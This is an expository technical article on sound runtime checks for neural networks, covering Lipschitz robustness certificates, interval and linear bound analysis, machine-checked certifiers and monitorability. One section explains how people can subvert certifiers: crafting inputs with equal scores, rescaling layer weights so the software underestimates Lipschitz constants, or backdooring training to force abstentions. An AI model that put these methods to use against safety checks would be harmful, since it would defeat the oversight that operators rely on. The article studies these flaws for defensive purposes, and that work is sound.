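# Sound and one-sided bounds in the runtime verification of neural networks

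## What a runtime check of a neural network decides

A runtime check of a neural network is a computation that runs while the network is in use and returns a verdict or a numerical bound on the network's behaviour. It may concern the current input, the network's output for that input, or the outputs the network would have produced for slightly different inputs. The practice comes from runtime verification in ordinary software, where a small program called a monitor compares the events or states of a running system with a specification. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) lists spacecraft, aircraft and partly automated vehicles among the systems that already use such monitors.

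Some checks of neural networks rely on statistics or trained detectors. Others compute a sound bound, a limit that the true quantity never crosses within the stated scope. Sound bounds are often one-sided, meaning they rule out one kind of error but not the other.

### Scores, margins and local robustness

For a runtime check, a neural network is a function N that takes a vector of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another vector, N(x). Each of the network's layers multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights fixed in training, and most layers then apply a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer, written ArgMax(N(x)), is the class with the highest score.

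A post office might sort letters with a machine that uses a neural network to read each digit of the postcode. The machine uses the network's answer only if a check passes; otherwise a clerk reads the digit. The network could be one that Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) trained for *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. It has eight hidden layers of 128 neurons each and classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

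Suppose that for one envelope the network gives the digit 7 a score of 9.0, the digit 1 a score of 5.4, and every other digit less than 5.4. The margin of 7 over 1 is 3.6. In general, if i is the winning class and j a competitor, the margin is N(x)ᵢ − N(x)ⱼ. The margin alone is not very informative because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten would make every margin ten times larger without changing any of the network's answers.

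The post office cares about changes to the image. Local robustness captures this. A classifier is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

ArgMax(N(x′)) = ArgMax(N(x)) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is usually the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or nine pixels by 0.1 each. The definition is useful to a recipient who never sees the original image. If dirt or tampering has moved the image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the received image, so local robustness at the received image means the network would have given the original the same answer.

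How can a machine check a statement about every nearby image without trying them all? Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a method that compares each margin with a threshold:

margin > L · ε, for every competing class.

L is a Lipschitz constant, here the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If L is 10 for every pair of digits and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 3.0. The margin for our envelope is 3.6, so 7 keeps the highest score throughout the neighbourhood and the machine may use the answer. At ε = 0.4 the possible fall is 4.0, which is more than the margin, so the envelope goes to the clerk.

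Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build this arrangement into the classifier. They add an extra output, written ⊥, which the network returns whenever the margin is too small. Their first theorem states that if an input passes, meaning the extended network returns anything other than ⊥, then the answer matches the original network's and the original network is locally robust at that input. Some inputs must fail, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has boundaries between its classes, and a tiny change to an image close enough to a boundary can change its class.

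Robustness also differs from correctness. A network may classify a badly written 1, and every image within ε of it, as a 7. The check should pass that image, because it tests only robustness. In Tobler and colleagues' MNIST results, 95.74% of test images pass the check and about 95.4% both pass and are classified correctly, so a few dozen of the 10,000 images passed with the wrong digit.

### Language models and the probability of a string

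A language model is also a network that turns inputs into scores, but one run of it gives only the scores for the next token, a word or fragment of a word. What users receive is a whole string of tokens. It is therefore more convenient to treat the model as a probability distribution over strings. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) gives the standard formula, in which a special end token marks the point where the string stops:

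p(w₁…w_N) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_N | w₁…w_{N−1}) · p(end | w₁…w_N).

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, and the end token then has probability 0.8, the string has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. With a prompt, the calculation is the same except that every probability is also conditioned on the prompt. The product shrinks quickly as the string gets longer, and a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Software therefore normally adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

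Even if a language model's next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, its probabilities for all finite strings may sum to less than one, with the rest assigned to infinite strings. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example with two symbols, a and b, in which neither a nor the end token can follow a b. Once the model emits a b, it keeps emitting b forever, so every finite string that contains a b has probability zero. A model is called "tight" if its probabilities for finite strings sum to one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives a sufficient condition for tightness from a lower bound on the end token's probability that depends only on the length of the text so far.

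A runtime check can calculate the probability of a generated string with little extra computation, whereas exact local robustness is often intractable for large networks, as *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) notes. The model already computes a probability for each token as it generates the string, and multiplying these gives the string's probability, provided the software that draws the tokens uses the same probabilities. A second model can score the same string, so the two results can be compared directly. But this calculation covers only one string. The probability that a model reveals a password in *some* wording is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that reveal it, which cannot be calculated from a single output.

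### Before deployment and at run time

Verification usually means checking a network before anyone uses it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether a network N satisfies a property ψ(N(x)) for every x in a set X of admissible inputs. In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample, and proving that none exists proves the property. Testing is weaker because each test covers only one input in X.

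The set X can be as small as the neighbourhood of one image or as large as everything the network could receive. Verification quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, which makes roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Verifiers do not enumerate them, but complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, can need time exponential in the size of the problem, and the faster incomplete ones lose precision on deep networks, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). After seven annual competitions between such tools, neural network verification still "remains an open problem", according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

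A runtime check covers only the current input or output, so it requires less work than checking the whole input space. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives an example involving networks used to certify the safety of a controlled system such as a spacecraft. Let the system's state have d coordinates between 0 and 1, let L bound how fast the relevant functions change, and let c be the required precision. A naive check of the whole space uses a grid of about (L/c)ᵈ points, while checking only the path that the system follows takes about L/c points. With L/c = 100 and six coordinates, the naive check needs about a trillion points and the path check needs about a hundred.

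Nobody knows the system's path in advance, so Henzinger and colleagues' monitor computes a region that must contain the system's states over a short horizon, such as the time a vehicle needs to stop. It then verifies the safety condition on that region. Their proof requires each computation to finish before the next observation arrives. In the competition, by comparison, the time limits for a single benchmark may add up to six hours.

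The other reason to wait until run time is that many properties matter only for inputs that occur. A classifier may treat two nearly identical images differently, but this harms no one if neither image ever turns up. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) therefore define robustness for a *run*, a finite sequence of actual decisions. A run is robust if no two of its inputs are close together but have distant outputs. Every run of a classifier that is robust everywhere meets this condition, but a run that meets it does not show that the classifier is robust everywhere. Their monitor stores past decisions and searches them for neighbours of the new input. It does not use the network's internals, and they ran it on models with more than 350 million parameters.

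In the post office example, Tobler and colleagues' 95.74% is an offline result, averaged over test images. The post office can't use it to judge an individual envelope on the belt, and can use it to predict tomorrow's average only if tomorrow's handwriting resembles the test set. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) also contrasts offline results with certification at run time, which guarantees answers individually. A shift in the data can then no longer create false confidence, but the system needs a fallback for answers without a guarantee.

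Runtime checks usually depend on some work done before deployment. Tobler and colleagues compute their Lipschitz constants once, after training, which took 20 minutes for one of their networks and hours for another. Checking an output against the stored constants then takes about 8 milliseconds. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) splits the work by region. Before deployment, a verifier marks the part of a robot controller's input space where its actions are provably safe. At run time, a shield lets every action through in that region and elsewhere replaces unsafe actions with certified safe ones.

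Not every property can be checked at run time. The post office would most like to know whether the digit is right, but checking that requires the true digit, which the network is meant to find. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe this problem as peculiar to perception. Ordinary runtime verification can often measure the state it has to judge, but a perception monitor has no ground truth and must look for errors indirectly, through a second sensor, physical plausibility, consistency over time or the network's internal activity. Checking local robustness does not require ground truth, because its definition does not refer to the true class.

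### Verdicts, misses and false alarms

A verifier can return three verdicts on a robustness query. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes them as 1 when the verifier has proved robustness, −1 when it has found a nearby input with a different class, and 0 when it has reached no conclusion. In a runtime check, these are a pass, an alarm and an undecided verdict. The machine in the post office can only use the network's answer or send the envelope to the clerk. If it is to use only answers that pass, it must send the envelope to the clerk after an undecided verdict as well as after an alarm.

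| | Behaviour is acceptable | Behaviour is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass**: the system uses the output | correct pass | **miss** |
| **No pass** (alarm or undecided): the system refuses or flags the output | **false alarm** | correct refusal |

A miss is a violation that the check lets through. A false alarm is acceptable behaviour that the check refuses or flags, even if only because it failed to find a proof. The property determines which column a case belongs in. For the postcode reader, a violation is a lack of local robustness at ε = 0.3, so a digit that is read robustly but wrongly belongs in the left-hand column.

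Tobler and colleagues' experiment nearly fills in the table. Of 10,000 test images, 9,574 passed the check and 426 did not. They also attacked the network with several standard methods that search for a nearby image of a different class, and these succeeded on about 254 images. If the check is sound, it correctly refused all of these. That leaves about 172 refused images on which no attack succeeded. Some may be false alarms and others may be violations that the attacks failed to find. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, so it shows only that there were at most about 172 false alarms, under 2% of the images. A sound check has no misses, which follows from the proof of soundness rather than from these counts.

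The two errors harm different people in different ways. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures them separately. Residual hazard is the danger that remains despite the monitor, and safety gain is the danger the monitor removes. Together they add up to the danger of the unmonitored system. Availability cost is the useful work lost to the monitor. A check that refuses everything has no residual hazard but makes the network useless. The verification competition scores this trade-off by giving 10 points for a correct answer and none for an undecided one, and deducting 150 for a wrong one. A tool that guesses therefore has to be right about 94% of the time to break even.

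### When someone wants the check to fail

All of this assumes that the check works as designed, and the most instructive cases are those where somebody has a reason to subvert it. Tobler and colleagues examined the software that Leino and colleagues had published with their method. The software followed the design described above, but its code had faults. One fault made it approve any output in which all scores were equal. Such an output should have been refused under the rule, because every margin is zero. Anyone who knew the weights could search for an input that produced such an output and obtain a pass at any ε.

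Whoever supplied the network could exploit another fault. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, with no special robustness, and then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the software then computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. They found a counterexample within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had approved.

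An attacker may also only want to cause refusals. Lorenz and colleagues show that someone who tampers with training can make a certifier abstain on most inputs. The certifier's guarantees still hold, but the fallback has to handle those inputs.

Whether the post office can rely on a pass therefore depends on who computed the constants, as well as on the inequality. If the post office computed them itself, with code it has reason to trust, a pass protects it against a prankster who alters envelopes by less than ε. If the network's vendor supplied them, the pass is only as reliable as the vendor is honest and competent. To evaluate any runtime check, we therefore need to ask who can rely on a pass, and when, if another party is trying to make the check fail.

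## Sound over-approximation of a network's outputs

The post office can rely on a pass from the postcode reader's check only if L is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. Likewise, any sound analysis may overstate what a network can do but must not understate it.

### Containment

Let S be a set of inputs and f(S) the set of outputs that the network f gives for them. Nobody can list f(S) for a real network, because S usually contains infinitely many points. An analysis therefore replaces f with a function f# that works on sets simple enough to store, such as boxes. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, call f# sound if

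f(S) ⊆ f#(S) for every set S that the analysis accepts.

Suppose the outputs must stay inside an allowed set P. If f#(S) lies inside P, then f(S) does too, and the property holds for every input in S. If part of f#(S) lies outside P, the result is inconclusive, because the network may produce some of those forbidden outputs or the over-approximation may have introduced all of them.

Sound over-approximation comes from abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary programs. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on particular values. A very coarse interpreter might keep only the sign of each number. It can determine the sign of any product exactly, but for the sum of a positive and a negative number it must return "any sign".

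A network is a chain of simple operations, and soundness carries over from the operations to the chain. Take two layers, f₁ followed by f₂, each with a sound counterpart. The first analysis gives a set f₁#(S) that contains every vector the first layer can produce. The second layer maps each of those vectors to something inside f₂#(f₁#(S)), because f₂# is sound for whatever set it receives. So

f₂(f₁(S)) ⊆ f₂(f₁#(S)) ⊆ f₂#(f₁#(S)),

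and the same argument covers a third layer or a hundredth. The designer of a verifier therefore needs one proof for matrix multiplication, one for ReLU and one for each other operation, and never has to reason about a whole network. A single unsound operation breaks the chain for every network that uses it.

An analysis can be imprecise even when each of its steps is as precise as possible. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always zero, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. The interval [−1, 1] is the exact range for the difference of two unrelated numbers in [0, 1], so the subtraction step itself could not be more precise.

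### What intervals lose

The same thing happens in a small network. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y is never below −0.5. Interval analysis computes a lower and an upper bound on the result of each operation. When it subtracts [c, d] from [a, b], the smallest and largest possible differences give the interval [a − d, b − c]. The first column of results below covers the whole input range, and the other two cover the halves produced by splitting x₁ at 0.5.

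| Quantity | x₁ in [0, 1] | x₁ in [0, 0.5] | x₁ in [0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 2] |
| h₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 2] |
| x₁ − x₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| h₂ | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| y | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 2] |

Without the split, the analysis gives y in [−1, 2] and can't prove the claim, even though the claim is true. The network computes y = 2x₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₁ + x₂ otherwise, so the true range is [0, 2].

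The limit of −1 comes from combining h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1. The first needs x₁ = 0 and the second needs x₁ = 1, so no input produces both. Interval analysis keeps separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ but discards the fact that both depend on the same x₁ and x₂.

Splitting the range of x₁ in half restores some of the link, because x₁ can vary by only 0.5 within each half. Both halves give y ≥ −0.5, and together they cover every input, which proves the claim. With x₁ cut into n equal pieces, the lower limit becomes −1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, but no finite n proves y ≥ 0. Splitting also takes much more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

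### Linear relaxations

Another way to keep the link is to bound each neuron by a formula as well as by two numbers. DeepPoly, a certifier from 2019, stores a lower and an upper number for each neuron, plus a lower and an upper linear expression in other neurons. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact description of DeepPoly that also covers a second certifier, CROWN.

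Matrix multiplication is already linear, so its expressions are exact. ReLU needs an approximation only when its input z could have either sign. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the straight line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u) never falls below ReLU on that range. This gives the upper bound

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the lower bound, a certifier can use 0 or z itself, since ReLU(z) is never less than either.

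In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The input to h₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. To find a lower limit for y = h₁ − h₂, the certifier substitutes the lower expression for h₁ and the upper expression for h₂, because h₂ enters with a minus sign:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are zero, which gives y ≥ −0.5. This proves the claim without a split. Half of the x₁ in h₁ cancels against the x₁ in h₂, whereas interval analysis cancels nothing.

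The remaining error comes from the straight line, which is above ReLU everywhere except at its two ends. A verifier can remove this error by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases, since h₂ is linear in each. But n ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative can require 2ⁿ cases, so the computation needed for exact answers grows quickly with n.

In a deep network, the certifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. According to Singh and colleagues, this is the part of DeepPoly that takes the most computation. They describe a variant that stops after two layers and uses the numeric bounds stored there. It is faster and less precise but still sound, because the stored bounds are also valid.

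### The Lipschitz check

Both methods analyse a particular set of inputs, so a runtime check built on them has to run the analysis again for each new image. The Lipschitz check does most of its work in advance. If the margin at the received image is m, then the margin at every image within ε of it lies in

[m − Lε, m + Lε].

This interval is also an over-approximation, and the test m > Lε asks whether all of it is positive.

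To find L, one can bound how much each layer stretches distances. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so multiplying two inputs by the matrix increases the distance between them by at most this factor. ReLU can't move them further apart, because it never increases the difference between two numbers. The product of the operator norms therefore bounds the stretching of all the layers before the last. The margin between classes i and j depends only on the difference between rows i and j of the last matrix, which stretches distances by at most its Euclidean length.

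In the small network, the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and operator norm √2. The output row (1, −1) has length √2, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. At the centre of the input square, where x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the output is 1. The corners are the farthest points from the centre, at a distance of about 0.707, so y must lie between about −0.41 and 2.41 on the square, which also proves y ≥ −0.5. The lower limit is tighter than the one from the linear bounds but the upper limit is looser, so neither method is better in general.

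L has to be an upper bound on the true constant. Suppose the true constant for the postcode reader is 12.1, so that at ε = 0.3 the margin can fall by up to 3.63. An envelope with a margin of 3.6 should then go to the clerk. If the software uses an estimate of 11.9, it computes a possible fall of 3.57 and passes the envelope. The estimate is less than 2% too low, but the software has issued a certificate without a valid proof. An estimate too high by the same amount could only have sent more envelopes to the clerk.

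The usual way to estimate an operator norm is the power method, but its estimate can be too low, which is unsafe when the bound must be sound. The method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, and measures how much M lengthens the result. The operator norm is the most that M can lengthen any vector, relative to the vector's length, so the estimate approaches it from below. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which replaces M with MᵀM several times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and then takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, so this estimate approaches from above.

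Take a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves the other alone. Its operator norm is 3.

| Steps | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Both converge quickly, but only the right-hand column is safe to use at every step. If the power method starts from (0, 1), it returns 1 however long it runs.

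The choice of method also explains one of the faults in Leino and colleagues' software. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights are tiny, this added amount is larger than the length, and every step shrinks the vector further. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned a Lipschitz constant of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the true value of 10⁻⁵. Tobler and colleagues still consider the software good enough for training, which needs only an estimate, but not for certifying outputs in critical systems.

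### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each procedure requires and guarantees, and Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove that the guarantees follow. The procedure that computes operator norms guarantees that its result is at least the true norm. The procedure that checks an output guarantees that a positive answer implies local robustness, provided the stored constants are valid upper bounds.

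The second procedure takes the scores, the distance ε and the stored constants, but not the input image. Its guarantee covers every input that could have produced those scores. Its running time depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network.

Every step of the calculation must preserve the upper bound, including steps that most programmers would leave to a library, such as square roots. The certifier computes these with Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for the square root of x with the average of r and x/r. For the square root of 2, starting from 2, the first four guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. The guesses never fall below the true value, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still sound. Between Gram steps, the program also truncates numbers to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, then adds a bound on the truncation error.

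This caution could have made the constants too large to be useful, particularly because L is a product, so norm estimates that were each 10% too high across eight layers would more than double it. In practice, the proved certifier passed almost as many images as Leino and colleagues' unproved code. On the MNIST network, it passed only 0.02 percentage points fewer. On Fashion MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images, it passed 83.65% of test images at ε = 0.25, which is 0.05 points fewer than the unproved code.

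The restrictions on the network are a greater limitation. The certifier handles only dense networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The networks must also use ReLU and have no bias terms, which most networks add after each matrix multiplication. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best such network that Tobler and colleagues trained classified 57.7% of images correctly, and computing its constants took 19 hours. It was both correct and certified on 35.95% of images at ε = 0.141. They cite 78.1% for the best network of a less restricted design, whose certifier is unproved.

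Tobler and colleagues' Dafny proof assumes some of the mathematical facts that the certifier uses, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the Frobenius norm is at least the operator norm. These are standard theorems, so the main risk is that they were stated incorrectly. The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds.

### Interval observers

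A network that steers a vehicle acts on a state that keeps changing, so a runtime check may have to bound the state as well as the network's output. An interval observer keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each state variable and updates both at every time step so that the true value always lies between them.

Suppose a vehicle is between 100 and 102 metres along a track and travels at between 9 and 10 metres per second. One second later, it must be between 109 and 112 metres. If a position sensor with an error of at most 1 metre then reads 110, the vehicle must also be between 109 and 111. Its position therefore lies in the overlap, from 109 to 111, and the observer starts the next step from that interval.

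The argument is the same as for the layers of a network, with time steps in place of layers. If the current interval contains the true state and the update is sound, the next interval contains the next true state. If a neural network chooses the speed, the observer can pass the interval of positions through f# to get an interval of possible speeds and continue as before. The guarantee holds only while the starting position, the speed and the sensor error are within their assumed limits. If the predicted and measured intervals don't overlap, at least one of these limits was wrong.

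Interval bounds can become looser over time, as they do across layers. For example, suppose a state with two coordinates turns by 45 degrees and shrinks by 10% at each step, so that it spirals towards zero. An observer that encloses the state in a box with horizontal and vertical sides has to fit a new box around the turned one at each step, so the sides grow by a factor of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27. After ten steps the box is about eleven times as wide as at the start, although every state in the original box has moved to about a third of its original distance from zero. The bound stays sound but soon becomes too wide to be useful, unless designers prevent this growth with corrections from sensors or with coordinates that turn along with the state.

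### Sound and useless

In the extreme case, a certifier is sound because it never issues a certificate. This corresponds to an f# that always returns the set of all possible outputs. Similarly, a program that always returns "no" would satisfy Tobler and colleagues' specification for the output check, since the guarantee applies only when the answer is "yes".

The definition should not also require a bound to be useful, because usefulness depends on the question. The interval [−1, 2] for the small network proves that y cannot fall below −1.5, but it leaves open whether y can fall below −0.5. A soundness proof therefore needs to be accompanied by a pass rate measured on inputs like those the system will meet. Tobler and colleagues' pass rate on MNIST shows that their certifier is far from the extreme case, which the Dafny proof could not have shown.

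Training networks to suit the analysis helps a good deal in avoiding vacuous bounds, but Mirman and colleagues proved that it can't always succeed for interval analysis. They consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with alternating negative and positive labels. A network with one hidden layer must give the right label everywhere within a distance α of each point. Interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. For α = 0.1 that means 25 points, even though the neighbourhoods then cover only a tenth of the line.

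A network with one hidden layer can be robust on all these points, but interval analysis cannot prove it. Each active neuron adds a positive or negative amount to the slope of the network's output. These amounts can cancel, but the width of the computed interval depends on the sum of their absolute values. A network needs many opposing contributions to switch between labels many times, so the interval around at least one of the points becomes too wide to exclude the wrong label.

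Their more general theorem covers feed-forward ReLU networks of any depth and needs only three points on a line. However, it has a stricter requirement that the proof must work for neighbourhoods that almost touch.

Mirman and colleagues offer these results to explain why, when they wrote, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary networks reached more than 95%. The theorems make this explanation plausible, but they concern points on a line, so we can't infer from them how much of the gap on photographs comes from interval analysis. They also concern a single pass over each neighbourhood. Splitting a neighbourhood into small enough pieces can still produce a proof, if the network's score stays safely away from zero there and there are few enough pieces to analyse.

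### Who checks the checker?

Researchers have usually proved certifiers sound on paper, one design at a time. The faults in Leino and colleagues' software show that a correct proof on paper does not guarantee correct code. Programmers can also change a certifier's mathematics after the proof, for example to make it faster.

Singh and colleagues automate the proof that a certifier's mathematics is sound. The user writes the certifier's rules in a small language, ConstraintFlow, and ProveSound then checks that each rule preserves containment. A certifier must be sound for infinitely many networks, but each rule involves only a neuron, the neurons feeding it and any others that the rule mentions. ProveSound therefore represents just these neurons, with symbols in place of weights and bounds. It then uses Z3, an automatic solver for logical and arithmetic formulas, to check whether any values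 satisfy the old bounds but violate the new ones. If none do, the rule is sound.

ProveSound was tested on seven existing certifiers, including DeepPoly, CROWN and plain interval analysis. It verified DeepPoly's rule for ReLU in about 1.5 seconds and its rule for matrix multiplication, with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, in about 15 minutes. It was also tested on rules with random errors inserted. It found the error in DeepPoly's matrix multiplication rule in about 10 seconds, but took 23 minutes to find one in DeepPoly's rule for max pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several values. Even the slow cases are acceptable because these checks are done once per certifier.

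A proof from ProveSound holds for networks with any number of layers, but only up to the chosen number of neurons per layer. It applies to the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, and the large libraries that run DeepPoly or CROWN may differ from those rules. The proof by Tobler and colleagues covers the code that runs, but only for one method and one narrow class of networks. In both cases, the user still has to trust the proving software and the statement it proved.

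When rules can be checked automatically, it matters less who writes them. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) used language models to write them. A model proposes several rules for an operation, a second model repairs errors in the code, and ProveSound tests the remaining candidates. If every candidate fails, the software scores each one by how far its bounds miss the true outputs at sampled points, then returns the best candidate to the model with the counterexamples. The score guides the search but doesn't affect whether a rule passes ProveSound's test and is accepted.

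Gu and colleagues prove that the search must end in a sound rule if each revision lowers the score by at least a fixed amount. A model may not find such a revision, so the software stops after a set number of attempts. In their tests with four language models, GPT-5 wrote a sound DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, a function made of three straight pieces, without any counterexamples. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more rounds. Gu and colleagues say that no such rule existed for HardSigmoid, although Singh and colleagues had already reported verifying one.

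A sound rule may still be too loose to be useful, and a score that measures only unsoundness does not penalize this. For example, the rule "the output is between 0 and 1" would score perfectly for HardSigmoid, whose values always lie in [0, 1]. Gu and colleagues therefore also measured the percentage of correctly classified images that each rule could certify. For HardTanh, which is also piecewise linear, the generated rule matched the handwritten one, at 95% on one MNIST network and about 85% on one CIFAR-10 network. For ELU, which is curved, the generated rule certified only 14% on one MNIST network. There was no handwritten ELU rule for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the rule was loose or the network was not robust.

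Z3 could not check the rules for three curved functions, ELU, GELU and sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues verified these by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly treats GELU as always rising, and takes the lowest and highest outputs from the two ends of the input range. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. For inputs between −2 and 1, the described rule would therefore give a lower limit of about −0.05, when the true minimum is about −0.17. If the generated code follows the description, the rule is unsound, and so is any certificate that depends on that limit.

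## One-sided bounds and the errors they leave

An over-approximation that is too large sends some robust envelopes to the clerk but never lets a fragile one through. Other checks make the opposite error and let some fragile envelopes through. A check's description does not always make clear which error to expect, and the quickest way to tell is to ask which of its verdicts the user can trust.

### Trusted verdicts

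Let r be the true risk of using an output, on any numerical scale, and let t be the highest risk the user will accept. A check can rarely compute r itself. If it computes an upper bound u ≥ r, then u ≤ t proves that r ≤ t, so a pass is reliable. If u > t, either the risk is too high or the bound is loose, so an alarm is inconclusive. If the check instead computes a lower bound l ≤ r, then l > t proves that r > t, so an alarm is reliable. If l ≤ t, the risk may still be too high, so a pass is inconclusive.

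| Sound bound on the risk | Trusted verdict | Inconclusive verdict | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | pass | alarm | false alarm |
| Lower bound | alarm | pass | miss |

For the postcode reader, r could be the largest lead that any other digit gains over 7 within distance ε. The post office wants r to be negative, which means that 7 stays ahead everywhere within that distance. For the envelope with a margin of 3.6 and L = 10, the Lipschitz check gives an upper bound on r of −0.6 at ε = 0.3, so the envelope passes. At ε = 0.4 the bound is 0.4, so the check is inconclusive.

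An attack searches the nearby images and gives a lower bound on the largest lead, because the lead in any one image cannot exceed the largest. Suppose that in the best image the attack finds at ε = 0.4, the digit 1 still trails by 0.5. Then r is between −0.5 and 0.4, and the envelope is undecided. If the attack instead finds an image in which 1 leads by 0.2, the network is not robust there, and no better analysis could change that. Searching a language model's outputs for harmful ones also gives lower bounds, although bounds on how often harm occurs usually hold only with a stated probability.

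Whether a bound is "upper" or "lower" depends on the quantity being bounded. A lower bound on the margin is an upper bound on this risk, and either one makes a pass reliable. Stating which verdict can be trusted is therefore clearer than stating the direction of the bound.

### What a monitor can observe

Loose bounds can make a check one-sided, and so can the property being checked. When a check only observes a system as it runs, the property may rule out one of the two verdicts. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) identifies which properties allow which guarantees.

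In their account, a trace is the sequence of events that a system produces, and it may stop or go on forever. A property P is a set of traces, namely those that satisfy it. A monitor reads a trace event by event and may accept or reject it. It must base any verdict on a finite part of the trace, and it may never withdraw one. They then define three guarantees:

- A monitor is *sound* for P if every trace it accepts satisfies P and every trace it rejects violates P.
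- It is *satisfaction-complete* if it accepts every trace that satisfies P.
- It is *violation-complete* if it rejects every trace that violates P.

A monitor that never reaches a verdict is sound, just as a certifier that never issues a certificate is.

Suppose the trace is a language model's output, the events are tokens, and the property is that a forbidden string, such as a password, never appears. A monitor can compare the latest text with the password and reject as soon as the match is complete. No later text can undo the violation, so the monitor is sound and violation-complete. But it can never accept, because the password could still appear later, so the absence of a rejection doesn't guarantee that the property will hold.

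A property is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite part of the trace. Aceto and colleagues prove that the safety properties are exactly those with a sound and violation-complete monitor. For a property such as "the reply eventually contains a warning", a monitor can instead confirm satisfaction, but it can't confirm a violation while more text may follow.

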